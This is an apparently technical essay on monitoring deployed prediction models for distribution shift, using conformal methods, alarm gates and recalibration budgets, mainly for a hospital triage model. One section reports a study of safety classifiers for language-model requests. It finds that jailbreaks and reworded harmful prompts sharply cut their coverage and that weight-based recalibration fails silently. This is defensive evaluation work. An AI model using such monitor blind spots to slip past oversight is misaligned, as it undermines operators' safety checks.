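With a gate, the threshold stays the same until an alarm, so two identical patients who come in on different days before then get the same list, and an auditor can certify the threshold. Continuous adjustment changes the threshold too often to certify, because under the certified-refresh protocol each new threshold would need its own calibration cases and its own share of the error budget.

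A gate also records when the calibration stopped being trusted. If a scanner breaks, adaptive conformal inference lengthens the lists until the miss rate is back at 10%, and the fault may go unnoticed. A fall in the working rate from 0.10 to 0.05 is unusual enough to be a clue, but the rate also varies without a shift, and the method sets no limit on how often such a fall would be a false alarm.

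Adding a miss monitor to the adjusted lists doesn't solve this, because the adjustment removes the evidence the monitor needs. The monitor that doubles its wealth after a miss and multiplies it by 0.889 after a covered case raises an alarm when the logarithm of its wealth reaches 3.0. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.01 allows at most 0.1t + 11 misses in t cases, which keeps that logarithm at or below 8.9 − 0.037t. If both start on the same day, the monitor can't raise an alarm after the first 161 labels, no matter how the patients change.

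A gate saves labels compared with scheduled recalibration, but not necessarily compared with continuous adjustment. A department that recalibrates every month on 100 new labels uses 1,200 a year even if nothing changes, whereas a gated one collects a new calibration set only after an alarm. But the miss monitor behind the gate also needs labels. If the department adjudicated 8 patients a day in quiet periods and went back to 40 after an alarm, it would take about eight days to detect a doubling of the miss rate. Adaptive conformal inference can run on the same 8 labels a day.

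### Forecasters that adapt and monitor themselves on the same errors

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when one stream of errors drives both the adaptation and the alarm. The study ran three pretrained forecasting models, each of which predicts the next 96 values of a series, on five public data sets: two of transformer oil temperatures, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. The models stayed frozen. An adapter rescaled and shifted their forecasts after each new error, and a conformal martingale computed from the same errors raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20. In the full version, an alarm made the adapter learn faster for the next 50 steps.

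The monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of the 135 clean runs, to which Han and colleagues had added no corrupted data. This monitor had no proven limit on false alarms, because it ranked each score against only the latest 250 and reset its wealth after every alarm. Han and colleagues therefore also ran the textbook version, which uses a growing reference set and never resets, on saved scores. It reached the alarm level in all 180 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, it would have done so in at most 9 runs on average.

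Many of these alarms may have been technically correct. Weather and traffic follow daily and seasonal patterns, so their forecast errors are not exchangeable, and the test is designed to detect that. But an operator can't use an alarm that sounds in every run to find out when the forecasts have got worse.

Han and colleagues isolated one cause by simulating data whose distribution never changes. Each score summarises the errors of one 96-step forecast. If the system issues a new forecast at every step, consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so an unusually high score is almost certain to be followed by more high ones. The bettor then gets a long run of small p-values and can win repeatedly, even though the distribution of the errors has not changed.

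The simulation had two versions, one with fresh noise for every forecast and one in which overlapping forecasts reused the same noise. The scores came from the true model, to rule out learning as a cause of alarms. Over 60 runs of 20,000 steps, the textbook martingale reached the alarm level in 2 or 3 runs with fresh noise and in 58 or 59 with reused noise, depending on the random numbers that broke ties. When the adapter was learning, the counts were 1 or 2 with fresh noise and 54 or 55 with reused noise.

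Han and colleagues prove that reusing labels makes the scores non-exchangeable even if the scoring model is exactly right, so the usual false-alarm limit does not apply to overlapping labels. With 96-step forecasts, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours, 0.5 at 48 steps and zero from 96 on. Scoring only every 96th forecast restores the limit, but they prove this only for the true model. The number of false alarms that result from overlapping labels was measured in the simulation and does not follow from the theorem.

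The findings on real data are descriptive. Scoring only every 96th forecast reduced the number of clean runs with an alarm from all 45 to 11 or 10, depending on how the labels arrived. This is a large improvement, but there is no proven limit on the alarm rate. The textbook martingale also raised an alarm in all 45 runs when it used the errors of frozen models, so adaptation was not necessary for the alarms.

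Adaptation could, however, hide a lasting change. The adapter adjusted to such a change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again. A detector that used the adapter's errors raised no alarm within 960 steps in any of 45 runs. Using the frozen model's errors, the same detector raised an alarm in 28 of the 45 runs and in none of the matching runs without a change. The same effect occurs in the triage calculation above, where the adjusted lists stop producing the extra misses that the monitor needs.

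The adapter also had a larger error than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons by Han and colleagues, which covered two realistic ways of receiving labels. In the first, each forecast's 96 outcomes arrive together once they are complete. In the second, every new observation immediately updates all the earlier forecasts of that moment. In the median comparison, the adapter's squared error was 60% larger under the first arrangement and 34% larger under the second.

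These losses don't prove that continuous adaptation is bad in general, because all 30 comparisons used one type of adapter, and another published method improved the forecasts on all four data sets other than weather. After a lasting change, the adapter's error was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's on those four data sets, but at least twice the frozen model's on the weather data. If an adapter helps after a change but does harm in ordinary times, that is a reason to adapt only when something has changed, provided a reliable alarm is available.

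The overlap problem occurs only when forecasts have overlapping target periods, as they would if a hospital predicted its bed occupancy for the next 96 hours, every hour. The triage department's labels don't overlap, since each diagnosis belongs to one patient. The hiding effect is more general, because it can occur whenever a monitor uses errors that the adaptation has already reduced.

### When the alarm works and the recalibration does not

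The case for recalibrating on an alarm depends on the recalibration succeeding. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a study from June 2026, tested both the alarm and the recalibration on four classifiers that flag harmful requests to language models. Besides the martingale described earlier, it used a simpler detector that compares the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed reference and needs no labels. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) or reworded harmful requests.

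In 694 of 800 streams, or 86.8%, the detector raised its alarm after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without a change. No change went undetected. In the other 106 streams, the detector raised an alarm before the change, on the matching stream, or both. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

These figures make detection look easier than it would be in practice. The test replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, which changes the scores a lot but does not necessarily reduce accuracy. The detector did worse on ordinary traffic. When harmless prompts came from five kinds of source, including creative writing and computer code, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the same mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The study measured this for only one of the four classifiers, but any detector that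 compares scores with a uniform reference can react to harmless variety.

The recalibration step followed the same idea as WATCH and took its weights from a simple statistical model that learns to tell old inputs from new ones. The model works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a classifier uses internally to represent a text, which had 768 to 4,096 entries. With so many entries and only a few hundred texts, the model could separate old from new perfectly. It then treated every calibration case as equally unlike the new inputs and gave each one the minimum weight of 0.1, which left the threshold practically unchanged because the weights were all equal.

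This happened for three of the four classifiers, and nothing in the output showed it. The software still returned prediction sets, and the effective sample size, a common check on such weights, was 300 out of 300, the best possible value. On reworded harmful requests, the coverage of one classifier, Llama Guard 3, had fallen to 17.5% against a target of 90%, and the reweighting raised it to 19%.

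Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before computing the weights solved the problem where the study retested coverage. On jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The study didn't retest coverage on other types of shift, and it examined compression for the third classifier only on data without a shift. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both ShieldGemma's and Llama Guard 3's did with 128, so an operator can't assume that moderate compression is enough.

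Even the successful cases have no guarantee. In theory, weights can correct only a change in the mix of inputs. More than that had changed here, because all calibration prompts were harmless and all prompts in the coverage test were harmful.

The study evaluated the detector and the recalibration separately, so it doesn't report coverage for a system that recalibrates when its own alarm sounds. With an average delay of 40 prompts, such a system would have few new inputs to learn the weights from, and after a false alarm it would reweight towards a change that had not happened. The 86.8% therefore doesn't measure how often the combination would restore reliable sets. The collapse of the weights is specific to recalibration from unlabelled, high-dimensional inputs. A department that recalibrates on 100 fresh diagnoses avoids this problem but has to wait for the diagnoses.

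### Triggered, periodic and continuous updates compared

Recalibrating on a fixed schedule is a third option, between waiting for an alarm and adjusting constantly. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) compared triggered with scheduled updates for Open RAN, a type of mobile network in which controllers and base stations can come from different manufacturers. The system maintains a digital twin, a simulation that has to match the live network closely enough to be useful for testing control actions. When the two drift apart, the system has to re-estimate the simulation's settings.

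In their simulation, the network changed every 40 measurements on average, and an update took 4 measurements. With triggered updates, the share of time during which the twin was out of step is roughly

(detection delay + 4) / 40.

When the monitored error changed by three standard deviations, the delay was 2.5 measurements, so the twin was out of sync 16% of the time. When it changed by half a standard deviation, the delay was 68.9 measurements, longer than the average time between changes, and the twin was never properly in sync. The two fixed schedules did about equally well for every size of change. Triggered updates did better than both once the change exceeded about 1.5 standard deviations.

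That crossover point is specific to this simulation because it depends on how often the network changes and how long an update takes. The comparison also counts only degraded time, not the effort of collecting labels, though labels take little effort here because the network makes measurements automatically. The pattern is more general, because the size of a change affects the detection delay but not the wait for a scheduled update.

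The triage department shows the same pattern. The table gives the average number of extra misses among labelled patients, assuming 40 immediate labels a day. The gate's monitor is given the new miss rate and starts with a wealth of 1, the schedule replaces the threshold every 30 days, and continuous adjustment uses γ = 0.01.

| Miss rate after the shift | Until the gate's alarm | Until the next scheduled update | In total with continuous adjustment |
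|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 60 | 5 |
| 15% | 12 | 30 | 3 |
| 12% | 28 | 12 | 2 |

Compared with a monthly schedule, the gate prevents many misses after a large shift but allows more after a small one. Continuous adjustment has the fewest extra misses in every row. The table favors it, however, because it assumes immediate labels, the best case for continuous adjustment, and because continuous adjustment can reach the target with full lists. The gate's figures are also optimistic, since in practice the new miss rate is unknown and the monitor may have lost wealth in a quiet period.

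Measurements from other fields support some form of updating after a large change. When Australia's electricity market switched to five-minute settlement in 2021, a 90% interval that Li had fixed beforehand covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with errors larger than any in the calibration data, a fixed 90% interval covered 74.6% of outcomes, while one adjusted after every outcome covered 87.8%.

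Continuous adjustment needs time, though. In closed-loop runs of only 27 to 35 decisions, Zhang and colleagues' adjusted interval covered 84% to 85% of outcomes after a change. The largest error it allowed for could grow by at most 1.75 percentage points in so few steps, but the new errors required an increase of 3.5 to 9.6 points.

After a large change, discarding the old scores can work better than adjusting from them. Li simulated a shift of five standard deviations at a known date. By the 50th forecast, intervals computed only from errors since that date were on average within 3.5 percentage points of 90% coverage, while the best of five adaptive methods was off by 5.2 points. After a central bank's policy decisions, which caused much smaller changes, all five adaptive methods did better than the fresh start. An operator who knows in advance when a new scanner will arrive can use these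 results directly. One who relies on an alarm also has to account for the detection delay, which Li's comparison doesn't include.

The two approaches can be combined. Zhang and colleagues' system corrects the twin's output after every measurement and rebuilds the simulation only after an alarm. In a test with real network software, they introduced eight changes in traffic, and the detector raised an alarm for five. Of the other three, one came during a rebuild, and continuous correction alone was enough for two.

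The missing alarms did no harm there, because the twin still matched the network. In a hospital, continuous adjustment could keep lengthening the lists to compensate for a broken scanner without raising an alarm. A department that adjusts its lists continuously can avoid this by running its miss monitor on the original, frozen threshold, because every adjudicated diagnosis shows whether that threshold would have missed it. An alarm then means that the original calibration no longer fits the patients, even if the adjusted lists still meet their target.

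## How should a gate be set up where errors are costly?

Suppose the triage department keeps a fixed threshold, runs a miss monitor on it and withdraws the lists after an alarm. Before the first patient arrives, it has to decide how much harm it will accept before the alarm and what will replace the lists afterwards, and these choices determine the rest of the design.

### From tolerable harm to labels

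The tolerable miss rate depends on how often the fallback misses. Suppose senior doctors would write the lists after an alarm, and their lists omit the true diagnosis for 14% of patients. The model's lists are then worth using as long as their miss rate is no higher than 14%. No monitor can quickly detect a rise to just above that limit, so the department also chooses a higher rate, here 20%, that it must detect early.

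The department sees 200 patients a day, so a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% causes 20 extra misses a day. If the department accepts an average of 200 extra misses before the alarm, the monitor can take ten days on average to detect the rise. Clinicians adjudicate 40 randomly chosen patients a day, which gives the monitor 400 labels in ten days.

The original 99 calibration patients are too few. Their certified allowance is about 17.5%, so the monitor described below would need almost four months to detect a rate of 20%. The department therefore collects calibration data from 1,000 patients before it opens the gate, which lowers the allowance to 12.2%.

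The monitor then bets that the miss rate is 20% rather than 12.2%. A miss multiplies the wealth by 0.20/0.122 = 1.64, and a covered case multiplies it by 0.80/0.878 = 0.91. If the true miss rate is 20%, the log-wealth grows by 0.0244 per label on average.

The department divides the initial wealth equally among 365 bettors, one starting each day of the year, so that the test keeps its power after quiet periods. The alarm sounds when their total wealth reaches 40, which limits the false-alarm probability to 2.5% a year if the certificate is correct. The bettor who starts on the day of the shift has 1/365 of the money and must multiply it by 40 × 365 = 14,600 to trigger the alarm alone. The logarithm of 14,600 is 9.6, so this takes about 9.6/0.0244 = 390 labels, or just under ten days.

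That is an average, and roughly one such shift in ten would take more than 15 days to detect. Smaller rises take much longer. A rise to 15% would typically go undetected for more than three months and cause about 1,000 extra misses, because these bets lose money on average when the miss rate is below 15.8%. If the department reserves half of each bettor's money for bets on a 15% miss rate, the wait falls to about two months, and a rise to 20% takes less than a day longer to detect.

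### Choosing the false-alarm budget

Lowering the monitor's allowed false-alarm probability from 2.5% to 1.25% delays its alarm by about 28 labels. If a shift to 20% occurs, that delay means 14 more misses among all patients. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious a false alarm is.

After any alarm, the department uses the fallback until it has 1,000 new labels, which takes 25 days. During that time, 5,000 patients get a doctor's list instead of the model's. If nothing was wrong with the model, the doctors' lists miss four more patients in every hundred than the model's would have, so a false alarm causes 200 extra misses.

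Let π be the probability of a harmful shift during the year, F the number of misses that a false alarm causes, and c the number of extra misses for each unit of log-wealth the monitor has to gain. The part of the expected loss that depends on the budget δ is

(1 − π) × δ × F + π × c × ln(1/δ).

The first term grows with δ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

δ = π/(1 − π) × c/F.

Here one unit of log-wealth takes 41 labels. Each label represents five patients, with 0.1 extra misses per patient, so c is about 20.5. If π = 0.2, the best budget is 0.25 × 20.5/200, or about 2.6%. If the doctors' lists missed only one more patient in every hundred than the model's, F would be 50 and the best budget would be about 10%, so a department with a good fallback can use a more sensitive alarm.

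The formula treats the budget as the actual false-alarm rate. The actual rate is lower when the lists miss only 10% of patients, so the best budget may be somewhat larger than the formula gives. Another 2.5% for wrong certificates brings the total to 5% a year.

### The fallback and the reserve

Longer lists are the easiest fallback, but they may not be long enough. A threshold that used to miss 5% of patients brings the miss rate back to 10% or less only if the shift has no more than doubled misses at that threshold. The department can still switch to longer lists as a precaution when the total wealth reaches 10, about a day and a half before the full alarm, while the monitor keeps scoring the original threshold.

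After the full alarm, the model should abstain, and senior doctors have to make the diagnoses without it. The department therefore needs enough of them for 200 patients a day. If it has too few, it should decide beforehand which patients they will see first.

Clinicians should also have time reserved for labeling the new calibration set. If they can adjudicate 100 patients a day after an alarm instead of 40, collecting 1,000 labels takes 10 days instead of 25, and a false alarm leads to 80 misses instead of 200.

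### Late or scarce labels

The table repeats the calculation for a rise to 20% when final diagnoses take 30 days and when clinicians can adjudicate only five patients a day:

| Labels | Time until the alarm | Extra misses with 200 lists a day | Lists a day that keep extra misses near 200 | Time to collect 1,000 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a day, immediate | 10 days | 200 | 200 | 25 days |
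| 40 a day, 30 days late | 40 days | 800 | 50 | 55 days |
| 5 a day, immediate | 78 days | 1,560 | 25 | 200 days |

With a 30-day delay, 600 of the 800 extra misses occur before the first label from the changed population arrives. To limit these early misses, the department can give lists to only 50 patients a day and adjudicate 40 of them, or find a definitive test that gives faster labels for a random sample. It should also shut the gate before any known change, such as installing a new scanner.

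The delay is also a reason to use a smaller false-alarm budget, which the formula puts at about 1.2%. A false alarm now keeps the gate shut for 55 days, while each unit of evidence still takes as many labels as before.

When labels are immediate but scarce, the number of extra misses before the alarm depends on the share of patients who get labels, not on the number of labels a day. If clinicians adjudicate one patient in five, the lists cause about 200 extra misses before the alarm whether the department gives out 200 lists a day or 25, though the smaller department takes longer to reach that total.

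Recalibration is the harder problem with five labels a day. Labeling 100 patients takes 20 days, but a set that size is too small for the monitor. The department would have to pay for extra adjudication after each alarm. If it can't, the safer choice is the reversed gate, which stays shut until the labels show that the miss rate is acceptable.

### When treatment changes the label

All these calculations assume that the label is what the model should have predicted, which may no longer hold once doctors act on the predictions. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this problem confounding medical interventions. One of their examples is TREWS, a warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Its warnings lead doctors to give antibiotics sooner, which may prevent the shock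 and make a correct warning look false in the records.

Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but doctors tend to treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, so the untreated ones are not a random sample. The sample also changes as doctors' trust in the system changes, which can make a monitor of the average error raise a false alarm or miss a real change. In principle, the hospital could correct for this by weighting patients by their probability of treatment, but that probability is hard to estimate while trust is changing.

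Feng and colleagues instead monitor the outcome among patients with the same predicted risk. They show that the untreated patients are enough for a valid test if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded facts, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. Under the second, doctors may use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

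For example, suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but doctors recognise and treat the sickest, so the risk among the untreated is only 20%. If the whole group's risk rises to 40% and the gap stays at ten points, the rate among the untreated rises to 30% and the monitor detects the full change. If doctors also get better at picking out the sickest and the gap grows to 20 points, the rate among the untreated stays at 20% and the monitor detects no change.

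Both conditions also require that past outcomes in the monitoring data don't influence the model's later predictions. A hospital that keeps retraining its model therefore has to set aside patients for monitoring. If doctors treat every high-risk patient, the false-alarm limit still holds, but the test has no data on those patients, who matter most.

Feng and colleagues tested their monitor on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged. The model's predictions stayed well calibrated when they retrained it continually.

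This problem affects diagnoses less than predictions of future events, because the patient usually has the disease before treatment starts. But treatment can destroy the evidence. If doctors give antibiotics because a list includes a bacterial infection, later cultures may be negative and clinicians may record another diagnosis. The department should take samples before treatment where it can.

### When review decides who gets a label

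Sending difficult cases to review creates another bias. Suppose the department reviews the 20 most uncertain patients each day and gets final diagnoses for all of them and for 20 of the other 180. The lists omit the correct diagnosis for 30% of the reviewed patients and 7.8% of the others, or 10% overall. But half of the labels come from reviewed patients, so the recorded miss rate is about 19%. The monitor would typically raise a false alarm within two weeks.

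Here the department knows the right weights because it chose how many patients of each kind to label. Each adjudicated patient from the other group represents nine patients, and the weighted miss rate is again 10%. A simpler method, though, is to draw 40 of the day's 200 patients at random and feed only those to the monitor. Reviewed patients outside the draw can still help doctors understand the model's errors. The calibration patients should come from the same kind of draw.

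### What the rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to an AI-enabled medical device in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device then needs no new submission if it follows the manufacturer's plan and the device remains safe and effective. FDA's current nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

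In the 2024 version of that guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers to set performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance for each planned change, and to commit to not releasing a change that fails them. It gave observed drift as an example of a trigger for retraining, so a manufacturer could include recalibration after an alarm in its plan.

The plan also limits what the manufacturer can do after an alarm. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard to judge the result, so it needs a new submission. The maker of a triage system could also need one if it switched from final diagnoses to faster proxy labels.

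The monitoring questions in the 2024 text covered whether the manufacturer had a risk-based plan to track real-world performance and, if not, why none was necessary. They also covered how the manufacturer would notice changes in patient subgroups, respond to unexpected failures and decide whether to go back to an earlier version. None was about a false-alarm limit, statistical power or a maximum detection delay.

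In the 2027 fiscal year, the FDA wants to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifecycle (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI in August 2026. The paper covers monitoring but sets no current regulatory expectations, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

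Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them under a written plan. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The article doesn't prescribe a statistical test or an error rate. Under Article 43 of the 2024 text, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified in the original one.

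The application dates are less clear. The triage model could count as high-risk in two ways, because the 2024 Act lists emergency patient triage in Annex III and covers many medical devices through Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk obligations are delayed by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028.

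But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to products under Section A of Annex I. Both can be correct if the delay covers only the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, since Article 72 is in a different chapter. Article 113 of the amended Act determines which dates apply, and a provider should check it before deciding to wait for the later ones.

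### What to write instead of "no drift detected"

A verdict alone doesn't show how much the test could have detected. In MAPIE's example with an abrupt shift, the data change after case 1,080. The Simple Jumper raises the alarm at case 1,146, and the library's other method, which estimates the distribution of the p-values as it goes, raises it at case 1,253. At case 1,250, 170 cases after the shift, the second method would still have reported "No rejection".

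The department's report should state which hypothesis the monitor tested and how large a shift it would probably have detected by now. It should also give the number of labels, an upper limit on the miss rate, and the groups with too little data.

The following statement uses the gate above, with half of the money bet on a 15% miss rate. The statement's limits come from Fang's confidence sequence, and the limit for the last 30 days comes from one of twelve monthly sequences that share a 5% error budget.

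> The monitor raised no alarm from day 1 to day 90. It tests the hypothesis that our lists omit the true diagnosis for at most 12.2% of patients. If our calibration certificate is correct, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2.5% a year. We drew 3,600 of 18,000 patients by lot and have final diagnoses for 3,480, of which the lists omitted 358 (10.3%). The average miss rate since day 1 is at most 12.8%, provided that the 120 patients without a final diagnosis resemble the others. If the lists missed all 120, the limit is 15.7%. For the last 30 days alone, with 121 misses among 1,160 diagnoses, the limit is 15.8%. All limits are at the 95% level. If the miss rate had risen to 20% at least 17 days ago and stayed there, the monitor would have raised an alarm with a probability of about 90%. It would probably not yet have detected a rise to 15% that began within the last 30 days. These figures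 are averages over all past patients and do not guarantee the miss rate for the next one. We do not monitor patients over 80 separately, and we have too few diagnoses for children (104) to give a useful limit.
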